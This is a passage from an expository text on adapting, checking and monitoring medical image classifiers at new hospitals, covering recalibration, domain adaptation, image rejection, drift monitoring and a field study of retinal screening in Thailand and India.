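A new threshold can't fix a product that ranks local patients badly. Someone has to change the model or the images it receives, and the choice depends mainly on what the hospital can supply. Labelled local images allow simple corrections that the hospital can check. More ambitious corrections are possible with unlabelled images, but they sometimes make a model worse, and the hospital can't tell whether they have helped.

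### Remedies that need local labels

Recalibration changes only the model's output scores. A common version converts each score p to log-odds, ln[p ÷ (1 − p)], and replaces them with a × log-odds + b. Software fits a and b to the local diagnoses, which takes few labels because there are only two numbers to estimate. With a fixed at 1, the adjustment amounts to the correction for prevalence. As long as a is positive, the patients stay in the same order, so recalibration can't repair a poor ranking.

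Retraining the last layer can change the ranking. The developer keeps the network's features fixed and learns new weights for them from the local labels. This can reduce the weight on a misleading feature. DenseNet-121, a common network, computes 1,024 features per image, so the new weights could easily fit chance patterns if there are only 200 labelled patients.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the network, which requires many more labels. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) show how much the number of labels matters, although they trained new networks on the local images instead of fine-tuning existing ones. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and is 50% for random guessing. On a chest X-ray collection with 9,237 pneumonia images, the locally trained network reached 95.7%, compared with 79.1%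 for a network trained elsewhere. On an Australian brain MRI collection with only 78 Alzheimer's patients, the locally trained network reached 81.9%, compared with 92.2% for one trained elsewhere.

Fine-tuning an existing model should need fewer labels than training a new one, but it can overwrite features that worked. MedCLIP, for example, performed worse on children's X-rays after full retraining on adult X-rays.

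### Treating a shortcut as a calibration fault

Recalibration can correct some ranking errors if it adjusts scores differently for two groups of patients, as Kina and Petersen did for patients with and without chest drains. Their network had learned a different pneumothorax prevalence for each group. Its scores are therefore too high for patients with a drain and too low for patients without one when drains and pneumothorax are less closely linked than in the training data.

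The method starts with a network trained in the ordinary way. It divides a set of labelled images into those with a drain and those without, and weights the images so that ill and healthy patients count equally in each group. It then fits a separate calibration curve to each group, and adjusts a new patient's score using the curve for that patient's group.

Suppose 75% of patients with a drain have a pneumothorax, and 25% of patients without one do. An ill patient without a drain scores 0.5 and a healthy patient with one scores 0.6, although the ill patient should score higher. Correcting the scores to assume a prevalence of 50% in both groups changes them to 0.75 and 0.33, which puts them in the right order. But the correction can also reverse a pair that was already in the right order. For example, it lowers the score of an ill patient with a drain from 0.8 to 0.57 and raises that of a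 healthy patient without one from 0.35 to 0.62.

Both effects appeared when Kina and Petersen tested a DenseNet on CheXpert images. The table gives the AUC for patients whose diagnosis matches whether they have a drain (ill with a drain, healthy without) and for those whose diagnosis does not.

| Method | Drain fits | Drain misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.995 | 0.23 |
| Ordinary training, then recalibration by drain | 0.73 | 0.73 |
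| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Training that hides the drain from the features (CDAN) | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Much of the 0.995 came from recognising drains in patients whom doctors had already treated, so the fall to 0.73 overstates the loss. Recalibration adds no information about the image, so the network must already have learned something about collapsed lungs themselves. The paper concludes that the fault lay mainly in how the last layers used the features.

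The method also helped two foundation models with frozen features, though it may have overcorrected. For MedSigLIP, the AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.87 on patients whose drain status broke the training pattern, but fell from 0.89 to 0.76 on those who followed it. Kina and Petersen also tried penalizing the model during training when patients with the same diagnosis got different average scores depending on whether they had a drain. This did better than recalibration on MedImageInsight, the other foundation model, but worse on MedSigLIP.

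The 100 CheXpert test images included only 25 for each combination of drain and diagnosis. Each AUC in the table therefore comes from 50 images, and an AUC of 0.73 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.87. Recalibration again gave the best result on a second collection, SIIM-ACR, also with 100 test images.

It is harder to tell whether each new patient has a drain in a hospital than it was in this study. For CheXpert, the researchers used software to label drains and kept only the X-rays whose drain scores were in the top or bottom tenth. A hospital can't discard the other 80%, so it would need a better detector or someone to record the drains.

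### Making local images look familiar

A developer with unlabelled local images can adjust the images instead of the model, an approach called harmonisation. One method uses a Fourier transform to split each image into waves, sets the strength of the longest waves to values typical of the training images, and rebuilds the image. It leaves the shorter waves unchanged, so edges and fine detail should survive.

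Other methods use a generative network to redraw the image. *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection* (2026) describes TUNA-Net, which redraws adult chest X-rays to resemble children's. Developers can then train a pneumonia model on the redrawn images with the original adult labels, so the X-rays of children don't need labels. According to the paper, TUNA-Net recovered a substantial part of the lost accuracy.

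Redrawing images with a generative network is risky because the network learns any difference between the two collections, including a difference in how many patients are ill. If disease is more common in the training images than in the local ones, the network may add signs of disease to healthy lungs.

### Making features look alike across hospitals

Domain adaptation changes the network. The developer trains it on labelled images from the original hospital and unlabelled images from the new one at the same time. Xiong and colleagues give the general form of the loss:

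L = L_cls + λ × L_adapt

L_cls is the usual diagnostic loss on the labelled images, L_adapt measures how much the features differ between the two hospitals, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. The simplest L_adapt is the squared distance between the two hospitals' average features.

Domain-adversarial training measures the difference with a second network, the discriminator. Images from both hospitals pass through the same feature layers, and the discriminator tries to name each image's hospital from its features. Its loss, L_dom, is −ln of the probability it gives to the correct hospital. The discriminator learns to reduce this loss, while the feature layers learn to increase it and still diagnose correctly. The feature layers therefore minimise

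L_cls − λ × L_dom

Once the discriminator can only guess, a classifier trained on the first hospital's features should also work at the second.

Matching averages can fail when prevalence differs. In the study by Xiong and colleagues, for example, 23% of the images in an adult chest X-ray collection (RSNA) show pneumonia, compared with 73% in a children's collection. Suppose a feature is 1 for every patient with pneumonia and 0 for everyone else. It is perfect for diagnosis, but the adaptation loss penalises it because its averages are 0.23 and 0.73. To match the averages and stay correct on the labelled adults, the network has to give a 0 to 50 of every 73 children with pneumonia, so its sensitivity for children would be about 32%. A smaller λ reduces this error, but the adaptation loss still favours missing some of the children with pneumonia.

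### Results compared with plain training

Xiong and colleagues tested ten adaptation methods on 11 transfers from one image collection to another. They used three values of λ and saved each network many times during training, which gave more than 1,300 candidate networks for each brain MRI transfer. The table shows balanced accuracy for eight of the transfers. ADNI-1, ADNI-2 and ADNI-3 are phases of one Alzheimer's study, AIBL is the Australian collection, and LDD and CRD are chest X-ray collections from the data-sharing site Kaggle.

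The first two columns show results for networks chosen by their error on labelled images from the original collection, without using local labels. The last two show results for the best network available, which the researchers could identify only by using the local labels.

| Trained on → used on | Plain, chosen without labels | Adapted, chosen without labels | Plain, best available | Adapted, best available |
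|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI-1 → ADNI-2 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 88.2 | 93.2 |
| ADNI-1 → ADNI-3 | 82.8 | 83.5 | 90.2 | 94.2 |
| ADNI-2 → ADNI-1 | 77.4 | 78.2 | 85.5 | 89.2 |
| ADNI-2 → ADNI-3 | 82.3 | 81.7 | 88.1 | 92.0 |
| ADNI-1 and 2 → AIBL | 88.4 | 84.0 | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| RSNA adults → children | 74.0 | 75.3 | 81.8 | 89.7 |
| Children → RSNA adults | 72.4 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 78.4 |
| LDD → CRD | 66.8 | 79.3 | 79.1 | 83.5 |

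The best adapted network always beat the best plain one. But when the networks had to be chosen without local labels, almost all of the average gain came from the last row. Over the other seven transfers, plain training averaged 79.8% and adaptation 79.9%.

The "best available" columns also somewhat overstate the benefit of adaptation. There were far more adapted networks to choose from, and the researchers scored the winner on the same images they had used to pick it. The brain MRI test sets had only about 100 patients, so some winners probably scored highest partly by chance.

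The brain scan results loosely fit the concern about prevalence. Adaptation beat plain training in 13 of 18 comparisons between ADNI-1 and ADNI-2, where 48% and 41% of the people had Alzheimer's, but in 10 of 27 comparisons across the three transfers to collections where only 14% to 17% had it. Each comparison covers one method in one transfer direction. The collections also differ in other ways, and many of the gaps between adaptation and plain training are small.

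A method can also help when a network is adapted in one direction and hurt in the other. CoUDA, which was designed for medical images, raised the best result from 81.8% to 89.8% when the network was adapted from images of adults to images of children, but lowered it from 75.1% to 73.2% in the reverse direction.

Xiong and colleagues tried 12 other rules for choosing a network without local labels, and none was consistently reliable. One rule picks the network with the most confident predictions, so a network that confidently calls every patient healthy scores very well. On five of the transfers in the table, this rule chose a network with a balanced accuracy between 50% and 53%, which is little or no better than guessing.

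Larrea and colleagues had more success ranking models without labels, but they compared six foundation models that differed widely in accuracy, which is easier than picking one network from more than a thousand similar ones.

A few local labels help in choosing a network. Labelling 25 brain scans, or 5% of the images in the other collections, and picking the network that did best on them averaged 79.5% over all 11 transfers. The best label-free rule for each transfer averaged 78.2%, but nobody could have known in advance which rule that would be. Averaging the predictions of many networks gave 78.0% overall, but only 55.1% on the transfer from CRD to LDD, where the 5% sample gave 80.5%. For a large collection, even 1% can mean labelling more than 260 images.

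### Adapting while the model is in use

Test-time adaptation needs neither the original training images nor a separate training stage. The model adjusts itself to each batch of incoming images. TENT, the best-known method, does this by making the model's predictions more confident. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, it minimises the average entropy of the N images in the batch:

L = (1/N) × Σ [−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

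where p is the predicted probability of disease. The entropy is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.33 at 0.9 and 0.06 at 0.99, so lowering it pushes each prediction towards whichever answer is already ahead. This helps if the model is usually right. If an ill patient has a score of 0.4, however, the update pushes the score towards 0.

TENT changes only the network's normalisation layers. These layers subtract each feature's average and divide by its standard deviation, then multiply by one learned number and add another. TENT calculates the average and standard deviation from the incoming batch and adjusts the two learned numbers to lower the entropy of the network's predictions.

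An unusual batch can therefore cause a model to miss disease. Suppose a feature is 6 for ill patients and 2 for healthy ones. In a batch with one ill and nine healthy patients, the average is 2.4 and the standard deviation is 1.2, so the ill patient's normalised value is (6 − 2.4) ÷ 1.2, or 3. In an intensive care batch with five of each, the average is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so each ill patient's normalised value is only 1. A model that classifies patients as ill only at values of 2 or more would miss all five.

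*A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 adaptation methods against no adaptation on seven kinds of image. The tasks were to outline organs, tumours or other structures, so the results are only indirect evidence about diagnosis. The table gives Dice scores for an internal test without adaptation, then for outside images. The Fourier method is a version of the harmonisation method described above.

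| Task | Internal | No adaptation | TENT | Fourier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs, chest X-ray | 0.956 | 0.909 | 0.933 | 0.966 |
| Liver, CT | 0.895 | 0.660 | 0.692 | 0.778 |
| Thyroid nodules, ultrasound | 0.722 | 0.481 | 0.555 | 0.833 |
| Skin lesions | 0.928 | 0.853 | 0.856 | 0.926 |
| Bowel glands, microscope slides | 0.836 | 0.803 | 0.789 | 0.871 |

TENT improved results on four of these five tasks but did worse than no adaptation on the microscope slides, where only six of the 20 methods helped. On CT, TENT's overlap improved, but its error at the edge of the liver rose from 13.9 to 23.1. On brain MRI, its outline score rose from 0.523 to 0.615 for the part of the tumour that takes up contrast dye, but fell slightly for the whole tumour, from 0.747 to 0.729.

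The Fourier method looks much better, but on three of the five tasks it scored higher on outside images than the unadapted model did on its own collection. Restoring an image's familiar look shouldn't normally raise accuracy that far. The outside images may have been easier in some respects, or some of the gain may have come from something else, so a hospital shouldn't expect gains this large.

Yu and colleagues warn that clinics often process images one at a time or in small batches. Early errors can then feed into later updates until the model has drifted far from the original. Anyone who uses such a method should decide in advance which weights may change, by how much, and when the software must restore the original model.

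### Building robustness in before release

Developers can also use augmentation to prepare a model for hospitals whose images they have never seen. Augmentation randomly changes the training images, for example in brightness or noise, so that the network can't rely on their exact appearance. In the test by Mai and Hall, added noise raised the external AUC but lowered the internal one from 0.886 to 0.858. Their 509 training images came from one Spanish hospital network. When they instead took COVID-19 and pneumonia images from different networks, noise still helped, but a large gap between internal and external results remained. Noise can't remove a shortcut that comes from how the developers collected the data.

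Training on images from many hospitals exposes the network to more scanners and patients. But if disease is more common at some of those hospitals, the network can learn to recognise which hospital an image came from, as Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks did.

Researchers have designed training methods for data from several sources. Some match features between the sources, and others repeatedly hold one source back as a practice test or give extra weight to the source where the model does worst. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, not specific to medicine, in which carefully tuned plain training matched or beat the prominent methods. *Semantic Data Augmentation Enhanced Invariant Risk Minimization for Medical Image Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that such methods clearly beat plain training on retinal images. Because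 that paper also proposes its own method, an independent comparison with an equally well-tuned baseline would be more convincing.

These methods may also group images badly. *Rethinking domain generalization in medical image segmentation* (2025) points out that images from different scanners or protocols within one centre can differ more than images from different centres. A method that treats each centre as uniform would miss these differences.

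Federated training lets hospitals train a shared model without pooling their images. A central server sends every hospital the same model. Each hospital trains it for a while on its own patients and returns the new weights, and the server averages them:

new weights = Σ (n_k ÷ n) × weights from hospital k

where n_k is the number of images at hospital k and n is the total. The server sends out the averaged model and the cycle repeats. Large hospitals have the most influence, so the shared model may suit a small one poorly. Federated training also makes faults in the data harder to find, because no one can look at all the images together. Nor does it guarantee privacy, since the returned weights can reveal something about the patients, and developers often add further protection.

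### Retesting and regulatory clearance

A hospital should test an adapted model on local patients whose labels were not used to adapt it. It should run the original and adapted models on the same patients and compare their sensitivity and specificity at the thresholds it would use. If several sites share the model, each site needs its own results, because adaptation can improve accuracy at one site while reducing it at another.

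A test of test-time adaptation should use images in the same order and batch sizes as in daily work, including runs of unusual patients. The hospital also needs to log each change to the weights so it can tell which version produced a disputed result.

Adaptation can also take a product outside its regulatory clearance. Changing a threshold within the range the manufacturer allows is usually part of normal use, but retraining is not. In the US, a manufacturer generally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the change is covered by a "predetermined change control plan". This plan sets out the changes and how the manufacturer will test them, and the Food and Drug Administration authorises it in advance. In the EU, anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, though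 separate rules cover devices that hospitals make for their own use.

A hospital should therefore ask the vendor to make the change or confirm in writing that the product's clearance covers it. This applies to harmonisation software too, because a product that receives redrawn images may be running outside its intended use even if its weights are unchanged.

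## Rejecting images the model should not read

Some images should not get a result from a model, however well its developers have trained or adapted it. Software can check each image first and hold back the unsuitable ones. Three separate problems can make an image unsuitable, and no single check is good at finding all of them.

An image can be of the wrong kind, like the skull X-ray that Pedersen and colleagues found among PadChest's chest images. It can be ungradable, meaning too poor to read reliably, because it is blurred or part of the lung is missing. Pedersen and colleagues also found a file in the NIH collection that was nothing but uneven grey. Finally, a good image of the right body part can still be one the model is likely to misread, for example because the disease is faint.

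Researchers call an image out-of-distribution if it is unlike the training images, but a model doesn't always get such an image wrong. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) tested networks that outline organs and diseased areas, and found that they outlined some unfamiliar scans well and failed on some familiar ones.

### How the main detectors work

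**File-header rules** are the easiest check. A rule might accept a file only if its DICOM header describes a frontal chest X-ray. This stops a correctly labelled skull X-ray, but headers are often incomplete or wrong. In the data for *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, one header field gave the X-ray view for only 56.5% of 22,274 images. For 2.9% of those, a rule using that field would have accepted a side view as a frontal one.

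**A trained quality classifier** scores the image itself. People label images as good or poor, a network learns to tell them apart, and the hospital sets the score below which the software rejects an image. The network is reliable only for the kinds of fault in its training images.

**The model's top probability** is the highest probability it gives to any answer. The software might accept an answer with a probability of 0.97 and refer one with 0.55 to a doctor. This measure needs adjusting if the model's threshold for a finding isn't 0.5. At a threshold of 0.10, a score of 0.12 counts as a finding, but the top probability is 0.88, for "healthy". Chapagai and colleagues instead used the distance between the score and the threshold in log-odds, which is only 0.2 in this example.

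Rejecting images whose top probability falls below a cut-off doesn't require calibrated probabilities, because only their order matters. An overconfident model needs a higher cut-off. A general model may return a verdict with no score, as in *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026), so it has no top probability to compare with the cut-off.

**Distance in feature space** measures how unusual an image looks to the network. The software runs the training images through the network and records their features. It calculates the average features μ_c for each class c, and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary and which ones vary together. For a new image x with features f(x), the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is:

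D(x) = min over c of √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. An image with the values 2 and 2 has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1. An image with the values 2 and −2 is just as far from the average in a straight line, but its Mahalanobis distance is 8.9, because one feature is almost never high in a training image when the other is low. The software rejects images whose distance exceeds a cut-off, such as the distance that 95% of good images fall within.

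| Detector | Wrong kind of image | Ungradable image | Good image the model may misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header rules | Yes, if the header is right | No | No |
| Quality classifier | Sometimes | Yes, for faults it has learned | No |
| Top probability | Unreliable | Unreliable | Partly |
| Feature distance | Often | Sometimes | Poorly |

### Results for quality and unfamiliar images

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes AutoQC, a set of tools that helps developers clean up chest X-ray collections. The researchers used 21,862 X-rays, one per patient, from 39 centres in seven countries. They developed the tools on data from the UK and Spain and tested them on three other datasets.

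AutoQC's quality score had a specificity of 96.7% but a sensitivity of only 34.0%, so it missed about two thirds of the poor images. Most of the images it missed had scratches or missing pixels, which were especially common in one test dataset. When the researchers left out images with these faults, sensitivity rose to 100%. The score reliably found blur, low contrast and excessive sharpening, but it could miss most of the poor images at a hospital whose equipment produces a different fault.

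*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detectors of unfamiliar images on 14 medical datasets. The table gives AUCs for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The first figure in each cell is for related images, such as brain scans with a tumour when the network was trained on Alzheimer's disease. The second is for images from another field, such as heart scans.

| Detector | Microscope slides | Gallbladder surgery | Brain MRI |
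|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.50 / 0.33 | 0.54 / 0.78 |
| Mahalanobis, one late layer | 0.63 / 0.91 | 0.76 / 0.51 | 0.96 / 1.00 |
| Mahalanobis, many layers | 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 1.00 |

An AUC of 0.33 means the network was usually more confident about the unrelated images than about familiar ones. It had been trained to identify surgical instruments in gallbladder operations. When it predicted a grasper, its average probability was 79% on familiar images and 94% on images of robotic surgery in pigs, which showed different instruments, so a rule that accepted confident predictions would have accepted those images.

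The many-layer version's results look nearly perfect, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that they may be misleading. The researchers used examples of unfamiliar images to set its weights, and a hospital can't supply examples of a fault it hasn't encountered yet. This version also seems to respond mostly to differences in equipment and appearance. It did much worse on microscope slides that came from the same scanner and institution as the training images but showed a different type of cell.

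### Does confidence find errors at a new hospital?

Top probability is a weak detector of unfamiliar images, but it is hard to improve on for finding likely mistakes. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) tested nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, mostly without a change of hospital between training and testing. No advanced method consistently did better than top probability.

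Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, tested confidence measures on images from a new hospital. They pooled three American chest X-ray collections, holding back either the NIH images or CheXpert to stand in for the new hospital. To score a measure, they discarded answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and averaged the error rates among the answers that remained at each step. With top probability as the measure, the average was 15.3% on familiar images and 23.1% at the new hospital. The best method overall, which averages repeated readings with random parts of the network switched off, lowered the second figure only to 22.1%. Much of the rise may come from the classifier making more mistakes, but the confidence scores didn't filter those mistakes out.

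In Chapagai and colleagues' test, the convolutional network's confidence separated correct flags from false ones with an AUC of 0.65 at the training hospital, 0.61 at Stanford and 0.69 in Hanoi. Across both networks, the share of false flags could be lowered by 6 to 14 percentage points, a real gain, but achieving it meant discarding the less confident half of the flags. Saliency maps added almost nothing.

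A method that is better at detecting unfamiliar images can be worse at preventing mistakes. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) trained some networks to identify the body part shown in fetal ultrasound images and others to identify the scanner. The scanner networks were better at detecting images from other sites and cheaper machines. But the body-part model was generally more accurate on the images it kept when the researchers used the body-part networks' uncertainty, rather than the scanner networks', to decide which images to skip. An unfamiliar scanner doesn't always cause an error, so skipping images because of the scanner discards many that the model would have read correctly.

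### Why detectors miss subtle changes

A distance combines differences across all features, so a large change in one feature can be hard to detect. Suppose a network has 1,024 independent, normally distributed features. For familiar images, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45. If a new scanner shifts one feature by three standard deviations, the squared distance rises by only 9 on average. The detector's AUC would be about 0.56, barely better than chance, yet the model could make many more mistakes if the diagnosis depends heavily on that feature. An image of a skull might shift 300 features by the same amount, which would add 2,700 to the squared distance, and the detector would easily catch it.

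Some changes make diseased images more similar to the training images. If a soft CT kernel blurs away a small nodule, the network computes the features of a healthy lung, and the training set contains thousands of healthy lungs. Neither the distance from the training images nor the top probability will flag the image.

Halimi and colleagues offer another explanation, that networks learn to ignore differences irrelevant to their task, so the changes that cause failures don't show up in their features. This can't fully explain the problem for features from the last layer, because the model computes its score from them, and a change that didn't affect them couldn't alter the score. In Gutbrod and colleagues' surgical images, light smoke was hard to detect partly because it often lay away from the instruments, where it may also have done little harm.

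Rejecting a model's least confident answers works less well as images differ more from its training data. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found that, under stronger shifts, models were more often wrong with high confidence, so this method became worse at keeping the easy images.

### What rejection costs

Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are bad, and a detector has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It rejects 95 of the bad images and misses five, but it also rejects 495 of the 9,900 good ones. This means 84% of the 590 rejected images are good. If a member of staff spends two minutes checking each rejected image, stopping the 95 bad ones takes almost 20 hours of work.

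Published detectors are usually worse than this. With AutoQC's sensitivity and specificity, the software would reject 34 of the 100 bad images and 327 good ones, and the other 66 bad images would reach the model. If the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for good and bad images, reaching 95% on both measures requires an AUC of about 0.99. The one-layer Mahalanobis detector averaged an AUC of 0.79 on related images. Under the same assumption, a detector with that AUC would catch about 30 of the 100 bad images at a specificity of 95%.

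Adding detectors also adds false rejections. Three independent detectors, each with a specificity of 95%, would together reject 14% of good images, or about 1,400 here. Header rules are a sensible first step because they rarely reject a good image if the headers are accurate. Strict cut-offs make sense only where accepting a bad image would do serious harm.

Patients whose images are rejected may also be sicker than the rest. People in intensive care have more tubes and are positioned more awkwardly, so their X-rays are more likely to look unusual. Accuracy on the accepted images can then rise while the patients who most need a quick reading get no help from the model.

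### What should happen to a rejected image

The software must never count a rejected image as a negative result. It should show that the model gave no reading, state the reason, and leave the image in a doctor's queue. If the software also sorts the reading list, rejected images need a fixed place near the top, or they could end up below every image the model has scored.

What happens after an image is rejected depends on the reason. Staff can correct a wrong header or redirect an image that was sent to the wrong model. If the image is ungradable, staff should retake it, ideally before the patient leaves, up to a set number of attempts. If the retakes fail, the patient needs another kind of examination, which can mean an extra journey, as it did for people with ungradable retinal photographs in Thailand. If the image is good but the model is unsure, a doctor should read it without seeing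 the model's answer.

Some products have an output for doubtful cases. In *Role of an Automated Deep Learning Algorithm for Reliable Screening of Abnormality*, a product called qXR sorted chest X-rays from 35 Indian centres into normal, abnormal and "to be reviewed". The researchers excluded side views, images that didn't show the whole lungs and images of other body parts, so the study didn't test how qXR handles them. A buyer should test a product on such images before it goes live.

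### Monitoring the whole stream

Averaging the scores of several hundred images can reveal a fault that is too small to notice in one. In the earlier example of a scanner upgrade, every score rose by 0.045, less than half the normal spread among healthy patients, so no single score would look odd. But the average score of 400 healthy patients varies by only about 0.005 by chance, so a rise of 0.045 in that average is nine times the usual variation.

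The table shows roughly how long different checks would take for a model that reads 100 X-rays a day, 2% of them from patients with the disease.

| Check | Fault | Time to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Score distribution | All scores rise by 0.045 | Within a week |
| Rejection rate | Doubles from 6% to 12% | Within a week |
| 200 random images labelled each month | Specificity falls from 0.90 to 0.80 | First sample |
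| 200 random images labelled each month | Sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.80 | Almost two years |
| Every diseased patient labelled | Sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.80 | Six weeks, plus the wait for diagnoses |

The fall in sensitivity takes so long to detect because a hospital needs about 86 diseased patients for an 80% chance of noticing it, and a random sample of 200 includes only about four. The hospital can detect the fall sooner by using confirmed cases from its records, as in the test before purchase.

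In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) tested automatic monitoring on all 90,581 chest X-ray studies from Massachusetts General Hospital between July 2019 and June 2021. They combined header data, image features and the model's outputs into one index of how much the latest 30 days differed from the last three months of 2019. The index rose steeply when COVID-19 arrived and did not return to its earlier level.

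At a threshold that didn't depend on the pandemic data, the index gave no false alarms before Massachusetts declared an emergency on March 10, 2020. Its first alarm came about 27 days later. Much of the delay came from the 30-day window, which at first contained mostly older images. A shorter window would reduce the delay but give noisier results.

The alarm showed that the data had changed, but not whether the model had become worse. The AUC fell for enlarged hearts and rose for lung opacity (hazy or white areas). Merkow and colleagues call a high index a sensitive but not specific sign of changed performance. Its sensitivity is doubtful for enlarged hearts, because the AUC was within its usual range in only 71% of the periods when the index was normal. The researchers took the correct answers from radiology reports, so changes in how doctors wrote reports during the pandemic may explain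 some of the changes in AUC.

After an alarm, the hospital should therefore label recent cases and check the model's results against those labels, starting with cases from any scanner or software that changed shortly before the alarm. Hospitals still need to label cases regularly when there is no alarm, because a model can start missing disease while its scores and rejection rate stay the same.

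## Retinal screening in Thai and Indian clinics

Google's model for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, is one of the few medical image models that researchers have studied first on stored photographs and then in ordinary clinics, in work published from 2016 to 2025. The model stayed fairly accurate on photographs that specialists could read. In the clinics, it gave no reading for about a fifth of photographs, and in India these ungraded photographs led to roughly half of its referrals.

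### Grades and referrals

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina. Graders check a photograph of the retina for signs such as tiny bleeds and choose one of five grades: none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. In the proliferative stage, fragile new vessels grow. Half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years, according to Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025, *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*).

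Graders also check for macular edema, which is swelling at the centre of the retina. A flat photograph can't show the swelling itself, so they look for hard exudates near the centre, which are yellowish deposits from leaking vessels. This is less reliable than a cross-sectional scan, but screening clinics usually don't have the equipment for one.

The usual follow-up, as described by Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, depends on the grade:

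| Result | Follow-up |
|---|---|
| None or mild | Screening again in a year |
| Moderate | Another examination in six months |
| Severe, proliferative or macular edema | Ophthalmologist within weeks to months |

Studies of the model use two definitions of a positive case. Referable disease means moderate or worse retinopathy, or macular edema. Sight-threatening disease means severe or worse retinopathy, or macular edema. Grading a severe case as moderate is an error under the second definition, but a clinic that refers everyone with moderate disease will still refer the patient.

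### The 2016 results

Gulshan and colleagues trained ten neural networks on 128,175 photographs from three Indian eye hospitals and EyePACS, an American screening network, then averaged their outputs. They tested the model on 9,963 newer EyePACS photographs and 1,748 from three French hospitals, and scored it against the majority view of seven or eight ophthalmologists.

The AUC for referable disease was 0.99 on both sets. At a threshold chosen in advance for high sensitivity, the model had a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 93.4% on the American photographs. On the French photographs, a true external test, its sensitivity was 96.1% and its specificity was 93.9%.

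These figures cover only photographs that the ophthalmologists considered fully gradable. That excluded 1,158 of the American photographs but only three of the French ones, so the French set gave little indication of how accurate the model would be on poor-quality images.

The paper also reports a second analysis of the American set, which counts an ungradable photograph as a correct reason for referral. At the same high-sensitivity threshold, specificity fell to 84.0%. At the high-specificity threshold, the model flagged 767 photographs in the main analysis and 2,310 in the second. The 2016 paper therefore already showed that poor photographs could cause most of the referrals, but its abstract gives only the results for gradable photographs.

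### First tests in India and Thailand

*Performance of a Deep-Learning Algorithm vs Manual Grading for Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy* (Rajan, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports a prospective test of the model on 3,049 patients at two Indian hospitals, Aravind Eye Hospital and Sankara Nethralaya. The patients were new, but both hospitals had supplied training photographs for the 2016 model.

Brant and colleagues report that at one hospital, sensitivity for moderate or worse retinopathy was 88.9% and specificity was 92.2%. Both are lower than the 2016 figures for the American photographs at either threshold, so a different threshold can't explain the whole difference. At the other hospital, sensitivity was 92.1% and specificity was 95.2%. A second version of the model did better on retinopathy at both hospitals. For macular edema, it found more cases but also raised more false alarms, and specificity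 fell from 90.7% to 85.0% at the first hospital.

Thailand was a harder test for the model because the 2016 training photographs came only from the US and India. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared the model with human graders from Thailand's national screening programme on 25,326 gradable photographs from the programme, using a panel of international retina specialists as the reference standard. For moderate or worse retinopathy, the model's sensitivity was 97%, compared with 74% for the human graders, and its specificity was 96%, compared with 98%.

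This test still used stored photographs and excluded the ungradable ones. It showed that the model could find disease the existing graders missed, but it didn't show what would happen when a nurse used the model with a patient waiting.

### What nurses met in the Thai clinics

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that were trying the model (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*). Beede (2020) says the team visited the clinics, in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, regularly over eight months (*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

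Before the clinics had the model, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to an ophthalmologist, usually elsewhere. They emailed photographs that looked normal in batches covering several weeks, and typically got an answer one or two weeks later. Some sent abnormal ones by instant message and usually got an answer in days. Most nurses felt they could recognise retinopathy but not grade it. One told Beede and colleagues, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it."

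MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the screening process could take up to 10 weeks, while the model could in principle give a result in under 10 minutes. Nurses also hoped to learn from the model's results and to use them as support when doctors dismissed the nurses' own readings.

Poor photographs and slow connections caused many delays. MIT Technology Review reports that nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and that the software rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. A patient whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing these photographs.

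The software also had to upload each photograph for processing elsewhere, and several clinics had poor internet connections. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., but "for the first two hours we could only screen 10 patients".

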